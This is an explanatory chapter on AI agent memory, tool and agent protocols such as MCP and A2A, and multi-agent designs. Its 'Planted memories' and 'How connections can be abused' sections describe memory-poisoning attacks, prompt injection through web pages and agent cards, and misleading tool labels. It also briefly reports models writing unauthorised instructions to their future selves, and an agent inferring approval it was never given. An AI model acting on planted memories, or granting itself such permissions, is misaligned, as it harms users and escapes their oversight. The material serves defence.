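Memory that lasts across runs needs more organisation. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes it with two operations:

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ) and *c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ).

Before run *t*, the retrieval operation *ρ* takes the user's request *x*ₜ and picks out the relevant memories *c*ₜ from the store *M*ₜ₋₁. After the run, the writing operation *U* combines the old store with the record of the run, *τ*ₜ, to make a new store. In practice, these two operations involve six steps:

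- Select what is worth keeping. Ana's diet probably is, and the price of a flight nobody took probably isn't.
- Write it down, either in the original words or as a shorter statement. "Ana ordered steak" is shorter than "Ana ordered steak for a client", but misleading.
- Index it so that a later search can find it. A common method turns each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
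- Retrieve the memories that fit the current task.
- Update a memory when the facts change, for example if Ana starts eating fish.
- Forget what is out of date or no longer needed, or what someone has asked the agent to delete.

A simple system can leave out much of this. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that keeps every conversation in full and cuts it into overlapping pieces of 256 tokens. For each question, the system finds the 128 pieces whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. A second model reads each piece alongside the question and picks the best 15. The answering model reads at most 3,840 tokens of a history that may run to 115,000. Researchers call this approach retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

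### Choosing which memory to retrieve

Similar wording isn't always enough to find the right memory. *Generative Agents*, a 2023 paper by Park and colleagues, introduced an influential scoring rule for a simulated town in which language models played the residents. It gives each memory a score:

score = *w*₁ × relevance + *w*₂ × importance + *w*₃ × 0.995^*h*.

Relevance is the similarity between the memory and the current situation, and importance is the model's rating of the memory, both scaled from 0 to 1. The last term measures recency, where *h* is the memory's age in hours. In the original system, *h* reset to zero each time a character recalled the memory, and the weights *w* were all equal.

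Suppose the Lisbon agent is choosing a menu for Ana and has two memories about her food:

| Memory | Relevance | Importance | Age | Recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is vegetarian | 0.8 | 0.5 | 720 hours | 0.03 | 1.33 |
| Ana ordered steak for a client | 0.7 | 0.2 | 24 hours | 0.89 | 1.79 |

The wrong memory ranks higher, even though the right one is more relevant and more important. With a decay factor of 0.995 per hour, the recency score halves about every six days, which may suit diary entries but not facts that stay true for years. In this example, the right memory would rank higher if the weight on recency were below about 0.47. A better solution is to let the recency score decay for events but keep it at full strength for facts until something contradicts them. The agent could also retrieve both memories and have the model choose between them, but that brings back the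 problem of competing statements.

Recency does matter when a fact changes. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested this with tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. A user gave the agent a fact in one run and revised it in a later one, and the agent then needed the latest version to make the right tool call. These are the success rates with GPT-4.1 mini, with the range covering the three kinds of work:

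| What the agent received | Success after a fact changed |
|---|---|
| Full transcripts of earlier runs | 95–100% |
| A list of facts that overwrites old values | 75–100% |
| A summary rewritten after every run | 70–100% |
| The list of facts plus retrieved passages | 50–80% |
| Retrieved passages only | 35–70% |

Retrieval did worst because it returned the old and new values together with nothing to show which was newer. Adding retrieved passages to the list of facts reintroduced the old values. Bao and colleagues' system also relies on retrieval, but it correctly answered 91% of LongMemEval's questions about updated facts. It stores each message's time with its text, which probably helps, though answering a question is also easier than acting on the answer.

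An agent can retrieve the right information and still fail to act on it. In 55 of Mishra and Mishra's runs with retrieved passages, the context contained the correct new value, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Their study used mostly small models, but a spot check with the newer Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same overall pattern.

### Four ways to build a memory

Text stores, the simplest design, hold either original passages or short statements that a model has extracted. Mem0, a widely used commercial system, extracts statements and decides whether to add, update or delete each one. Bao and colleagues audited it on a standard test and found that only 1.9% of its decisions changed or removed a stored memory. When they switched off updates and deletions, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 69.4%.

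Graph memories store people, places and other things as points and the relations between them as links. Zep, another commercial system, also records when each relation held, so it can represent that Ana worked in Berlin until June and in Madrid afterwards. The links help answer questions that connect several facts, such as which colleagues share a departure city. But a model has to extract every link correctly, and a missing link can make such a question impossible to answer.

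In agent-managed memory, the model decides what to save and look up through tool calls. MemGPT, published in 2023, modelled this on how an operating system moves data between fast memory and disk. Its successor is a product called Letta. Coding agents now do something similar with ordinary files and search commands.

These designs don't reliably beat simple search. *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026) compares their average accuracy across six benchmarks, using the same older model, GPT-4o mini, for each. Mem0 scored 25.1%, Zep 26.6% and MemGPT 28.0%, while keyword search scored 48.8%. HippoRAG 2, another graph system, scored 53.2%, so using a graph doesn't by itself explain the low scores.

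Developers can also store experience in the numbers that make up a model. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. MemoryLLM adds a fixed-size pool of memory to the model's layers and updates it as new text arrives. Titans has a small memory network that keeps learning while the model runs, and learns more from surprising inputs. An agent with this kind of memory doesn't have to reread old text. But nobody can read what the memory holds about Ana, whereas a person can read, correct or delete a sentence in a text store.

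### What the benchmarks show

LongMemEval tests memory with 500 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. The questions cover single facts, facts spread over several chats, dates, and facts that later changed. Some questions can't be answered from the chats, and the assistant should say so. In the shorter version, each chat history is about 115,000 tokens long, which many current models can read at once.

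He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, tested 11 memory systems on this version and on parts of two harder benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, the accuracy was:

| What the model received | LongMemEval | PersonaMem-v2 | MINT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 17.6% | 28.5% | 8.5% |
| The full history | 84.0% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Plain retrieval, two rounds | 90.0% | 48.4% | 34.5% |
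| Best memory system | 84.0% | 45.9% | 38.4% |
| Worst memory system | 63.0% | 38.2% | 22.9% |

Plain retrieval beat every memory system on two of the three benchmarks. On the third, MINT-Eval, many questions require the model to combine evidence from across the history. Two memory systems beat retrieval on that benchmark, but giving the model the full history worked best.

He et al. traced the losses to two causes. Some systems lose information when they store it. MemoryOS kept 98.4% of a sample of facts without any loss, but Memory-R2 kept only 72.6%. Other systems keep the evidence but make it harder to find, because they reword it, split it up or mix it with unrelated material. The memory systems answered some questions that retrieval missed, but these gains were usually smaller than the losses.

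Bao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on four benchmarks, including LoCoMo, an older test with ten long conversations. Their retrieval system ranked first among memory systems in six of seven comparisons, though its lead on LongMemEval was only 0.13 percentage points, which is effectively a tie. But it stored a conversation of nearly a million tokens in 20 minutes, while the slowest system took 27 hours.

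These tests measure how well a system remembers conversations, which is only part of what an agent needs. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memory can give an agent the experience of a long-serving colleague. Its 451 questions are about particular websites, such as an online shop and an office service desk. They cover page layouts, how actions change the system, the steps in common jobs, recurring traps and false assumptions. The answers are in records of up to 500 earlier runs. These records total about 115 million tokens, over a hundred times the largest context windows mentioned earlier. A small model answers each question from the material the memory system finds.

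| Memory method | 100 past runs | 500 past runs | Time per question, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0 seconds |
| Plain retrieval | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 seconds |
| Retrieval plus notes on each run | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.2 seconds |
| Separate stores for screens, changes and notes | 58.6% | 57.0% | 27 seconds |
| Codex searching files | 69.9% | 68.7% | 177 seconds |
| Codex with a guide and search scripts | 74.9% | 70.1% | 108 seconds |

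Plain retrieval does much worse here than on conversations, and Codex, a coding agent that searches files, does best. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Codex ran on a stronger model than the retrieval methods did. Codex also takes three minutes, which is acceptable before booking a trip for six people but too slow before every click.

### Disputes over scores

Published memory scores are hard to compare. *MemDelta* (Wang, 2026) changed one component at a time on LongMemEval. Mem0 beat plain retrieval by 11 percentage points when retrieval used a small embedding model but lost by 1.2 points when retrieval used a better one, so a company could honestly report either result. The answering model matters just as much. Plain retrieval scored 47.2% with GPT-4o mini in *MemDelta* and 90.0% with GPT-5.6 Luna in He and colleagues' study, although the two retrieval setups also differed.

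Another problem with LoCoMo is the scoring of the 444 questions, out of 1,986, that a system should decline to answer. Their reference answers are empty, and *ATANT v1.1* (Tanguturi, 2026) found that a scoring program distributed with Mem0 marks every response to them wrong, including a correct refusal. In a public argument over Zep's claimed score of 84%, a co-founder of Mem0 insisted that these questions should be excluded. Tanguturi has a reason to criticise the benchmark, because his company sells a rival system that scored 8.8% on part of it. But anyone can check the scoring fault in the published code.

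Some of the reference answers are also wrong. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.4% of them are. A manual check in *LazyMem* (2026) found a similar rate, with errors in 19 of 314 questions. A lead of one or two points on LoCoMo therefore means very little.

### Planted memories

An ordinary prompt injection stops working when the context that contains it disappears, but if the agent saves the injected text as a memory, the text can affect later runs. Suppose a hotel page says that the company has chosen this hotel for all Lisbon trips and that bookings there need no approval. The agent may save this as a fact about the company. Next year it retrieves the memory without the page it came from, and the sentence looks like company policy.

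Early demonstrations of memory poisoning relied on fairly special conditions. AgentPoison, from 2024, assumed that the attacker could put entries directly into an agent's memory or reference documents. The attacker worded these entries so that a certain trigger phrase would retrieve them. MINJA, from 2025, assumed only that the attacker could use the agent as an ordinary customer and that the agent saved conversations in a memory shared across customers. Neither attack would work on a Lisbon agent whose memory belongs to one team and accepts no outside entries.

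Attacks through web pages and documents are a more realistic threat to an agent's memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports that an early one, Zombie Agents, needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, so a system that removes duplicates would stop it. Newer attacks are more efficient. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues placed text in documents, web pages and code that led an assistant to save a false memory about its user. The assistant saved it up to 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and up to 95% with Kimi K2.6.

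Saving the memory is only part of the attack, however. The agent also has to retrieve it at the right moment and act on it:

*P*(attack works) = *P*(saved) × *P*(retrieved, once saved) × *P*(acted on, once retrieved).

If the last two probabilities were 50% each, a memory that the agent almost always saves would cause harm in about a quarter of cases. The same caution applies to the success rates of 80% to over 99% that *OWASP ASI06* (2026) cites from academic studies. The article is by Vectorize, which sells memory software. It also reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, now lists memory poisoning among the top ten risks for agents.

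Attackers can still plant false memories in an agent that is selective about what it saves. *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack designed to survive a system that extracts only the important facts. A separate benchmark with the same name, *MemPoison* (2026), includes attacks that split the false information into harmless-looking pieces or have no effect until a certain context comes up. Defences that check memories as the agent writes them worked much less well against these attacks than against plainly false entries. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), saving and retrieving more memories makes agents better at long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

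### Private facts, deletion and drift

Memory can cause harm without an attacker. Suppose Ana tells the agent that she avoids certain foods because of an illness. The agent needs her dietary requirements to book the dinner, but the restaurant doesn't need her diagnosis. If the agent retrieves the whole memory and pastes it into the booking form, it reveals her illness while doing what she asked. Better retrieval could make this more likely, since the diagnosis is relevant to what she can eat.

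Memories are also hard to delete completely. If Ana asks the agent to forget her illness, the harness can delete that entry. But information about it may remain in a summary, such as "Ana needs special meals for medical reasons", or in an old conversation, a backup or a file of notes. If developers have trained the information into a model, the model has no single entry to delete.

The closest evidence comes from MEME, one of Bao and colleagues' benchmarks, which includes questions about deleted facts and about facts that depend on others that have changed. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best memory system answered 48% of the deletion questions correctly, and none got more than 10% on the dependent facts. When given all the relevant evidence in order, the same model scored 86% on deletions and 82% on dependent facts. These results show that memory systems often miss the consequences of a change,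 though the test measures only whether answers are right, not whether private data has been erased.

An agent's behaviour can also drift as memories build up. Suppose the user approves three budget flights without comment, and the agent saves "the user doesn't need to approve cheap flights". The user never gave that standing permission. The problem comes from the saved memory, not from a change in the model or harness, so a test on the day of installation wouldn't have revealed it. Drift can also start within a run. According to *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that some models in training had written unauthorised instructions into the summaries they would continue from.

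### Safer memory

The most useful defence is probably to record where each memory came from. "No approval needed at this hotel" means something different if it came from the finance department than if it came from the hotel's own website. The harness should record the source itself rather than leave this to the model, which may have read the attacker's text. It can then apply a rule, such as that a memory from a web page may inform a choice of hotel but can never authorise a payment. If each summary also lists the entries it draws on, the harness can rewrite the summary when someone deletes one of those entries.

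Users should be able to read and correct what an agent remembers, but few will go through 2,000 entries. The testers who clicked through dangerous permission prompts show the risk of relying on users to check. It makes more sense to show users the two or three memories that affect a decision, such as "Ana is vegetarian (her email, 4 September)" beside the dinner menu.

Expiry dates limit how long a false or private memory can do damage. A passport number could expire when the trip ends, and an approval after one booking. The *Generative Agents* formula gives old memories a low recency score, but they stay in the store and can still come up if nothing else matches. If everything expires after a month, though, the agent will also forget useful facts, such as Ana being vegetarian.

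Keeping users' memories separate would block attacks like MINJA. *AIM* (2026) labels each memory and search with a user, so a search for one person can't return another's data. This doesn't protect Ana from her own team's agent, which has good reason to access information about her diet. To protect her there, the memory also needs a note about who may see it. This is even harder when several agents share memory.

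Despite these risks, an agent without memory isn't necessarily safer. In Mishra and Mishra's study, agents without memory completed none of the tasks that depended on earlier runs, while agents with memory completed between 55% and 100% of the simplest ones. Memory also lets an agent remember what a user has forbidden. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract such instructions from the conversation and add them back each time it was compacted into a summary. More than 90% of the instructions survived, compared with 17% when they were kept only in the summary.

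On the Lisbon trip, the rule "never use a colleague's card" belongs in a list like that, which the harness adds to every new context. The harness should still block any payment that breaks the rule.

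## Connecting agents to tools and to one another

A harness can block a payment only if the payment goes through it. Much of the Lisbon job happens in software run by other companies, including an airline, a hotel chain and a payment service.

Suppose a company has 5 agents and uses 20 services. If each agent needs a separate connector for each service, the company needs 5 × 20 = 100 connectors. If all 25 systems follow one protocol, a shared set of message formats and rules, each needs one connector, 25 in total. A sixth agent then adds one connector instead of 20. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), engineers in supply chains and financial services repeatedly faced this problem because they had to write the same kind of code again for every new supplier.

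### Format, meaning and authority

A protocol makes sure that a message arrives in a form the other side can read, and a program can check this.

Agreeing on what a message means is harder than agreeing on its format. Two airlines might both return `"refundable": true`, although one refunds money and the other gives a voucher. Both messages are valid, so an agent that treats the fares as equal gets no error. Language models can help by reading a written explanation of the field, but only if somebody has written one.

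Identity and authority are even harder to verify. A sender may claim to be the airline and say that the user has approved a charge of €1,100. An agent can't confirm either claim from the message alone, and a fraudster has an incentive to lie about both.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic developed, connects agents to tools and data. In its July release announcement, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. (Automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly, so this says little about the number of users.)

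The harness contains an MCP client, and each supplier runs an MCP server. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, sets out the messages. For a flight search, they work like this:

1. **Connection.** The client needs to know the server's address. Each request includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so the two sides don't have to introduce themselves first.
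2. **Listing.** The client asks for the available tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and parameters, and how long the client may keep the list before fetching it again.
3. **Call.** The client sends the name of a tool and its arguments.
4. **Result.** The server returns text, structured data or an error, which the client should pass to the model if the model could fix it.

A server can also stop partway through a call to ask the user something. If the Lisbon agent asks an airline to hold two seats, the result might be:

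```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Hold two seats for a fee of €10?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "accept": { "type": "boolean" } },
          "required": ["accept"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "c2VhdHM6Mg"
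}
```

The harness shows the question to the user, then resends the original call with the answer and the `requestState` value, which lets the server resume where it left off. In May 2026 guidance quoted in TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask*, the US National Security Agency warned that protection against repeated actions "is not directly enforced by MCP". The airline therefore has to prevent double purchases itself.

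### How an agent gets permission

To book through the company's airline account, the agent needs an access token, like the one the PocketOS agent misused. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how the client gets one:

1. The client calls the airline's server without a token. The server refuses and points to a document naming the authorisation server it trusts, which is the system that issues tokens.
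2. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server. It can give a web address that leads to a description of itself, so the two need no earlier relationship.
3. The harness opens a browser, where the user logs in and approves particular permissions, such as searching and booking.
4. The authorisation server returns a one-time code, and the client exchanges it for a token. The client also has to supply a secret it created earlier, which makes a stolen code useless to anyone else.
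5. The client includes the token in every call, and the airline's server checks that the token was issued for that server.

The last check stops a dishonest hotel server from using a token it has received to access the airline's server. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, calls this failure audience confusion and regards it as the most common exploit in practice. For the same reason, a server must not pass the client's token on to other systems. If the airline's server needs a separate seat-map service, it has to get its own token for that service.

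If the agent later tries something the token doesn't cover, such as cancelling a ticket, the server reports which permission is missing and the client can ask the user for it. The agent can therefore start with few permissions, as the principle of least privilege requires.

Authorisation is optional in MCP, and the specification recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. A connection can therefore follow the protocol without having either safeguard.

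### What changed in MCP in 2026

Before the July version of the Model Context Protocol, a client had to open a session, and the server's reply contained a session number that tied the client to one machine. In the project's preview of the release, a search that used to take two requests now takes one, which any of the supplier's machines can answer.

To keep data between calls, such as a basket of seats, a server now returns an identifier that the model includes in later calls. The project considers this better than a hidden session, because the model can see the identifier and use it with several tools. But the harness may drop the identifier, like other details, when it compacts the context.

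The Model Context Protocol changelog also lists a stricter login check. When an authorisation server identifies itself in its reply, the client must now confirm that this is the server it meant to use. The new version isn't compatible with software that relied on sessions, but the project has promised at least twelve months' notice before it removes any other feature.

### Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent give work to another. Google launched it in April 2025, and the first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the agent giving the work can't see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

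Suppose the hotel chain has an agent for group bookings. The Lisbon agent's harness first fetches its agent card, a file at a fixed address on the chain's website. The card describes what the hotel's agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The harness then sends a message asking for six rooms from 13 to 15 October. The hotel's agent can answer at once or open a task, which has an identifier and is always in one of these states:

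| State | What it could mean here |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The hotel's agent has received the request |
| Working | It is looking for rooms |
| Input required | It needs to know whether anyone will share |
| Authorisation required | It needs approval for a deposit |
| Completed | It has returned a confirmation |
| Failed | The booking system broke down |
| Cancelled | The Lisbon agent withdrew the request |
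| Rejected | The hotel doesn't take groups |

The specification has a ninth value, "unspecified", as a placeholder. The harness can check the state from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or give the hotel an address to send updates to. The hotel returns the finished product, such as a booking confirmation, as an artifact, which can contain text, a file or structured data.

The status "completed" is only the hotel agent's report on its own work. The Lisbon agent can't see how the hotel's agent did the job, so it should look up the reservation separately if the hotel allows that.

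A2A also does little to ensure that agents use terms the same way. An agent card lists skills as names, tags and examples, and Ghumare points out that matching a job to an agent therefore still takes a model's judgement or a company's own list. For example, "group bookings" might mean six rooms at one hotel and at least ten at another.

Version 1.0 broke every program that read the previous version's messages. An agent can support both versions by listing two addresses on its card, and a client that doesn't state its version is treated as using the old one. The total of 25 connectors is therefore correct only if everyone upgrades together, and they don't. The official JavaScript kit, for example, took four months to catch up.

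### Other protocols

In June 2026, Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, classified nine open-source protocols on five dimensions. The table shows four of them:

| Protocol | Connects an agent to | Keeps state between messages | How it finds the other side | Message structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Tools and data | No | Known address | Several fixed forms |
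| agents.json | Tools and data | No | Known address | One fixed form |
| A2A | Agents | Yes | Central registry possible | Several fixed forms |
| Agent Communication Protocol | Agents | Yes | Central registry | Several fixed forms |
| agntcy | Agents | Yes | Central registry | Several fixed forms |
| LangChain Agent Protocol | Agents | Yes | Known address | One fixed form |
| Agora | Agents | Yes | Known address | Agents negotiate it |
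| Agent Network Protocol | Agents | Yes | Central registry | Agents negotiate it |
| LMOS | Both | Yes | Several methods | Several fixed forms |

The fifth dimension is content. MCP and agents.json exchange only structured data, while the others can also carry ordinary text.

Agora, a protocol from researchers at Oxford, takes the most unusual approach to establishing what messages mean. Two agents begin in plain language, write a document describing how they will communicate, and then switch to a more compact format. This can handle requests that no committee foresaw, but the negotiation takes time and uses tokens. Agora's designers argue that no protocol can be the most versatile, the most efficient and the easiest to adopt all at once.

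Sander and colleagues therefore expect several protocols to survive in separate layers, with MCP connecting agents to tools and a more flexible protocol handling long exchanges between agents. Their sample dates from mid-2025 and makes the field look more crowded than it is, because IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August. They also found that all nine protocols largely lacked privacy safeguards and policy enforcement, which is more worrying for an agent that handles passports.

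### Who has to prove what

When the Lisbon agent buys a ticket from the airline's agent, the two companies may never have dealt with each other before. Each party has something to prove:

| Party | What it has to prove | Current method | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | That they may use the company's account | Logging in and giving consent | Whether they would still consent much later |
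| The Lisbon agent | That it acts for this user, within limits | An access token with limited permissions | Whether the user wants this particular ticket |
| The airline's agent | That it belongs to the airline | A signed agent card | Whether the signing key is really the airline's |
| Whoever requests payment | That the user approved this charge | A separate payment protocol | Whether the approval covers the details |

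User consent is a weak point because the user gives it once, and the agent may rely on it hundreds of calls later. Dissanayaka writes that the login standard behind MCP can show that a grant is valid, but not that "the agent should have wanted it."

A signed agent card has a similar limit. The signature shows that nobody has changed the card since the owner of the key signed it. A fraudster can sign a card too, so the Lisbon agent's harness still has to check who owns the key and whether they can be trusted.

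Google Cloud and PayPal are working on the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which handles payment authorisation while the buyer's and seller's agents discuss products and prices over the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. To be useful, the proof that the user approved a payment should name the seller, the maximum amount and an expiry date. If the user has approved only "flights up to €3,000", a bank can check that a €2,900 charge is within the limit, but not that the tickets are for the right week.

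Longer chains make this harder. The airline's agent might pass the seat request to a partner airline's agent, which needs approval for a fee. In A2A, the partner's task moves to "authorisation required", the airline's agent can do the same with its own task, and the request travels back to the user. The credential should go directly, outside the chain, because every agent in the chain can read what passes along it. Marking a task this way doesn't grant permission, and a credential given for one interruption doesn't automatically cover later requests.

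### Who sets the standards

Most of this work now takes place in the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. A2A joined MCP there in August 2026. That month the Agentic AI Foundation had 247 member organisations, including Alibaba and Visa, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). Huawei, Lenovo and JPMorgan Chase had joined in February (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

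Geopolitechs reports that the foundation also plans to work with the two main bodies for internet and web standards, the IETF and the W3C, to turn these industry protocols into globally recognised ones. MCP already relies on a W3C format for tracing calls and on IETF standards for login, although two of the IETF documents are still drafts.

China's May 2026 policy on agents promotes national and industry standards for its own agent interoperability protocol, AIP. It supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. It also proposes exploring registration platforms where people could search for agents and look up each agent's digital identity, stated capabilities, developer and compliance certificates.

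A2A has no standard registry, so a Chinese platform of this kind would fill a gap. A hotel's agent could prove who runs it by pointing to its registry entry. But whoever controls the registry could decide which agents anyone can find.

### One standard or several

A single standard makes it easier to change suppliers. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) explains that open standards could let businesses mix agents and tools from different companies without custom connections. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that when one company owns a protocol, everyone else has to accept its product decisions. The foundation is promoting its own projects, but its point is plausible because A2A's supporters include direct competitors, who would have reason to avoid a protocol that one of them controlled.

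The number of connectors is only a weak reason to prefer one protocol to two. If the 20 services were split between two protocols, each of the 5 agents would need two connectors and each service one, making 5 × 2 + 20 = 30. That is five more than with a single protocol, and far fewer than the 100 needed without any shared protocol.

Incompatible identity systems would do more harm than incompatible message formats. If an American airline's agent doesn't recognise a Chinese registry's certificates, translating the messages won't help. Geopolitechs warns that incompatible Chinese and American systems could fragment AI much as the internet has fragmented, and argues that the two countries need to agree on at least some safety protocols, logs and permissions.

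So far, companies haven't chosen protocols strictly along national lines. Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant, Celia, to the agents inside apps. Tencent is using A2A to connect WeChat to assistants from Huawei and other phone makers, so that people can start messages and calls through those assistants. AIP could still become the main protocol in sectors where China makes its standards mandatory.

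### How connections can be abused

Each new connection adds a supplier that the agent has to trust. If an agent connects to 20 servers, and each has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year independently of the others, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. One compromised server may also affect how the agent uses the other 19, because tool descriptions from all 20 can end up in the same context, including any hostile text.

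A tool's description can mislead an agent without containing an instruction. MCP lets a server label how its tools behave, and many harnesses let agents use read-only tools without asking for approval. A dishonest server could label a tool that makes bookings as read-only. The specification requires clients to treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Names can mislead too, since two servers may both offer a tool called `search`. The servers' names may not be unique either, so the harness should add its own identifier.

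A tool can also change after the user has approved it. MCP lets servers change their list of tools at any time and notify clients that ask for updates. A harness could store a fingerprint of each approved description and ask the user for approval again if the description changes. That wouldn't catch a supplier who keeps the description but changes the program behind it, for instance to copy every passenger's passport number to someone else.

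Agent cards have the same weakness. Ghumare cites two attacks described by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In one, a fake card copies a trusted one but changes the address, so the Lisbon agent would send its booking to a stranger. In the other, the card's descriptions and examples contain a prompt injection. Checking the signature should catch the first attack if the harness already knows the real owner's key, but it doesn't stop the second if the card's owner wrote the hostile text.

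Skills are riskier in one respect, because they often include code that the agent runs on the user's own machine. Zhou and colleagues list five skill marketplaces, the smallest of which has more than 40,000 skills. The nearly 1,200 malicious skills from the ClawHavoc campaign would make up at most 3% of that marketplace and under 0.2% of the largest. These shares are only a rough guide to the danger, since marketplaces change in size and attackers can give their skills names that people are likely to search for.

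A trusted agent can also do harm on behalf of a less trusted one, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. The airline's agent can cancel any passenger's ticket. If a stranger's agent sends it Marek's booking number and asks it to cancel, the airline's agent may check that it can cancel the ticket but not that the stranger is entitled to ask. The new MCP identifiers make this check more important, because a server can no longer rely on a session to keep callers apart. The Agentic AI Foundation advises suppliers to check ownership on every call. A2A agents should also give the same reply when a task doesn't exist as when the caller isn't allowed to see it. Otherwise an attacker could try many task numbers and learn which ones are real.

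### Tracing and stopping a connected agent

When a failure involves several companies' systems, someone has to work out which system caused it. MCP now has standard names for the fields that identify a chain of calls, so investigators can follow a request from the harness through the airline's server to the systems behind it. This works only if each company keeps the record and is willing to share it. According to Ghumare, builders still complain that each layer has its own logs. Investigators also can't tell from a log of messages why an opaque agent made a choice.

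Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen one, and the user can withdraw permission early. But because every server gets its own tokens for the systems behind it, withdrawing the Lisbon agent's access to the airline may not stop a job that the airline has already passed to a partner, and it won't cancel the tickets. The harness therefore has to keep a list of unfinished tasks and cancel each one, though some of the other agents may refuse or have already finished.

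Companies can reduce the need for such clean-ups by limiting what each connection can do. In one of its own setups, GitHub gives its MCP server read-only access, sends changes through a separate job with its own permissions, and uses a gateway to control which tools an agent can see. The Lisbon team could similarly let the agent search every airline but require purchases to go through a separate payment step that accepts only approved sellers. A fake airline could still show the agent invented fares, but it couldn't charge the card.

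## Dividing work among several agents

Protocols let an agent pass work to another company's agent, but one harness can also run several agents for the same user. On the Lisbon trip, a separate agent could handle each departure city. The harness or one of the agents then has to decide which agent does what, what information they share and whose answer to use.

### Six ways to arrange the agents

One agent, the orchestrator, splits the job and gives the parts to subagents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a research product that works this way. The orchestrator makes a plan and saves it to memory in case its context gets too long. It then starts three to five subagents at once. Each receives an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its part. The subagents search in their own context windows and return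 only their findings. The orchestrator then either starts more subagents or writes the report, and a separate agent adds the citations.

A subagent has only the task information in its brief. If the brief is "cheap flights from Berlin on 13 October", with no latest arrival time, the subagent may well return a flight that lands too late, at 12:30 a.m. Anthropic's early orchestrators wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then researched the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025.

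In a pipeline, agents work in a fixed order, and each receives the previous one's output. One agent might choose flights, the next might choose hotels, and the last might book both. The output usually doesn't include the reasons for it, so the hotel agent may see that Ana arrives a day early but not know whether she needs a room that night.

Several agents can also each attempt the whole task without seeing the others' work. A program then takes the most common answer, which works for a question like "which day does everyone have to arrive?" Complete itineraries will rarely match, so a judge, usually another model, has to pick one.

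Debate starts the same way, but the agents then read and criticise one another's answers. After a set number of rounds, they vote or a judge decides. Each agent's context grows with every round because the agents exchange full arguments.

A maker agent can work with a checker agent, which compares the result with the request and sends back objections until it has no more or the attempts run out. The checker needs to see the original request and the finished work. If it sees only the maker's summary, it can't catch problems the summary leaves out.

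Large teams of agents, especially in software, often share a workspace. Each agent takes a job from a common list, edits its own copy of the project, runs the tests and merges its changes into the shared version. Agents learn what the others have done mostly by reading the current version of the files.

### Saving time and adding independent judgement

If searching for flights from one city takes ten minutes, one agent needs 30 minutes to search from three cities. Three subagents working in parallel need ten, plus perhaps four for the orchestrator to write the briefs and combine the results. Anthropic reports that running subagents and their tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, although the orchestrator had to wait for the slowest subagent in each group. The purchases on the Lisbon trip share a budget, so the agents can't safely make them in parallel.

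A team can also be right more often than any of its members. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%.

If the three agents always err together, the majority is right 80% of the time, and the two extra agents add only cost. Most real cases lie between this and fully independent errors. If the agents always agree on half of the questions and err independently on the other half, the majority is right 84.8% of the time.

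Voting can also reduce accuracy. If three agents are each right only 40% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. This is less of a problem when many wrong answers are possible, because the errors then split the vote. Sander and colleagues note that the most common answer from many runs of a small model can beat a single answer from a leading model.

### Why copies of one model err together

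Copies of a model share the same training, so they have the same gaps in knowledge and tend to make the same assumptions. They usually get the same instructions and documents too. Suppose a colleague in Berlin writes that the Lisbon meeting starts at nine, meaning Berlin time, which is eight in Lisbon. If three copies vote on the start time, they will probably all assume Lisbon time and choose the wrong hour. Copies do differ in small ways because a model picks its tokens partly at random, so voting removes careless slips better than shared misreadings.

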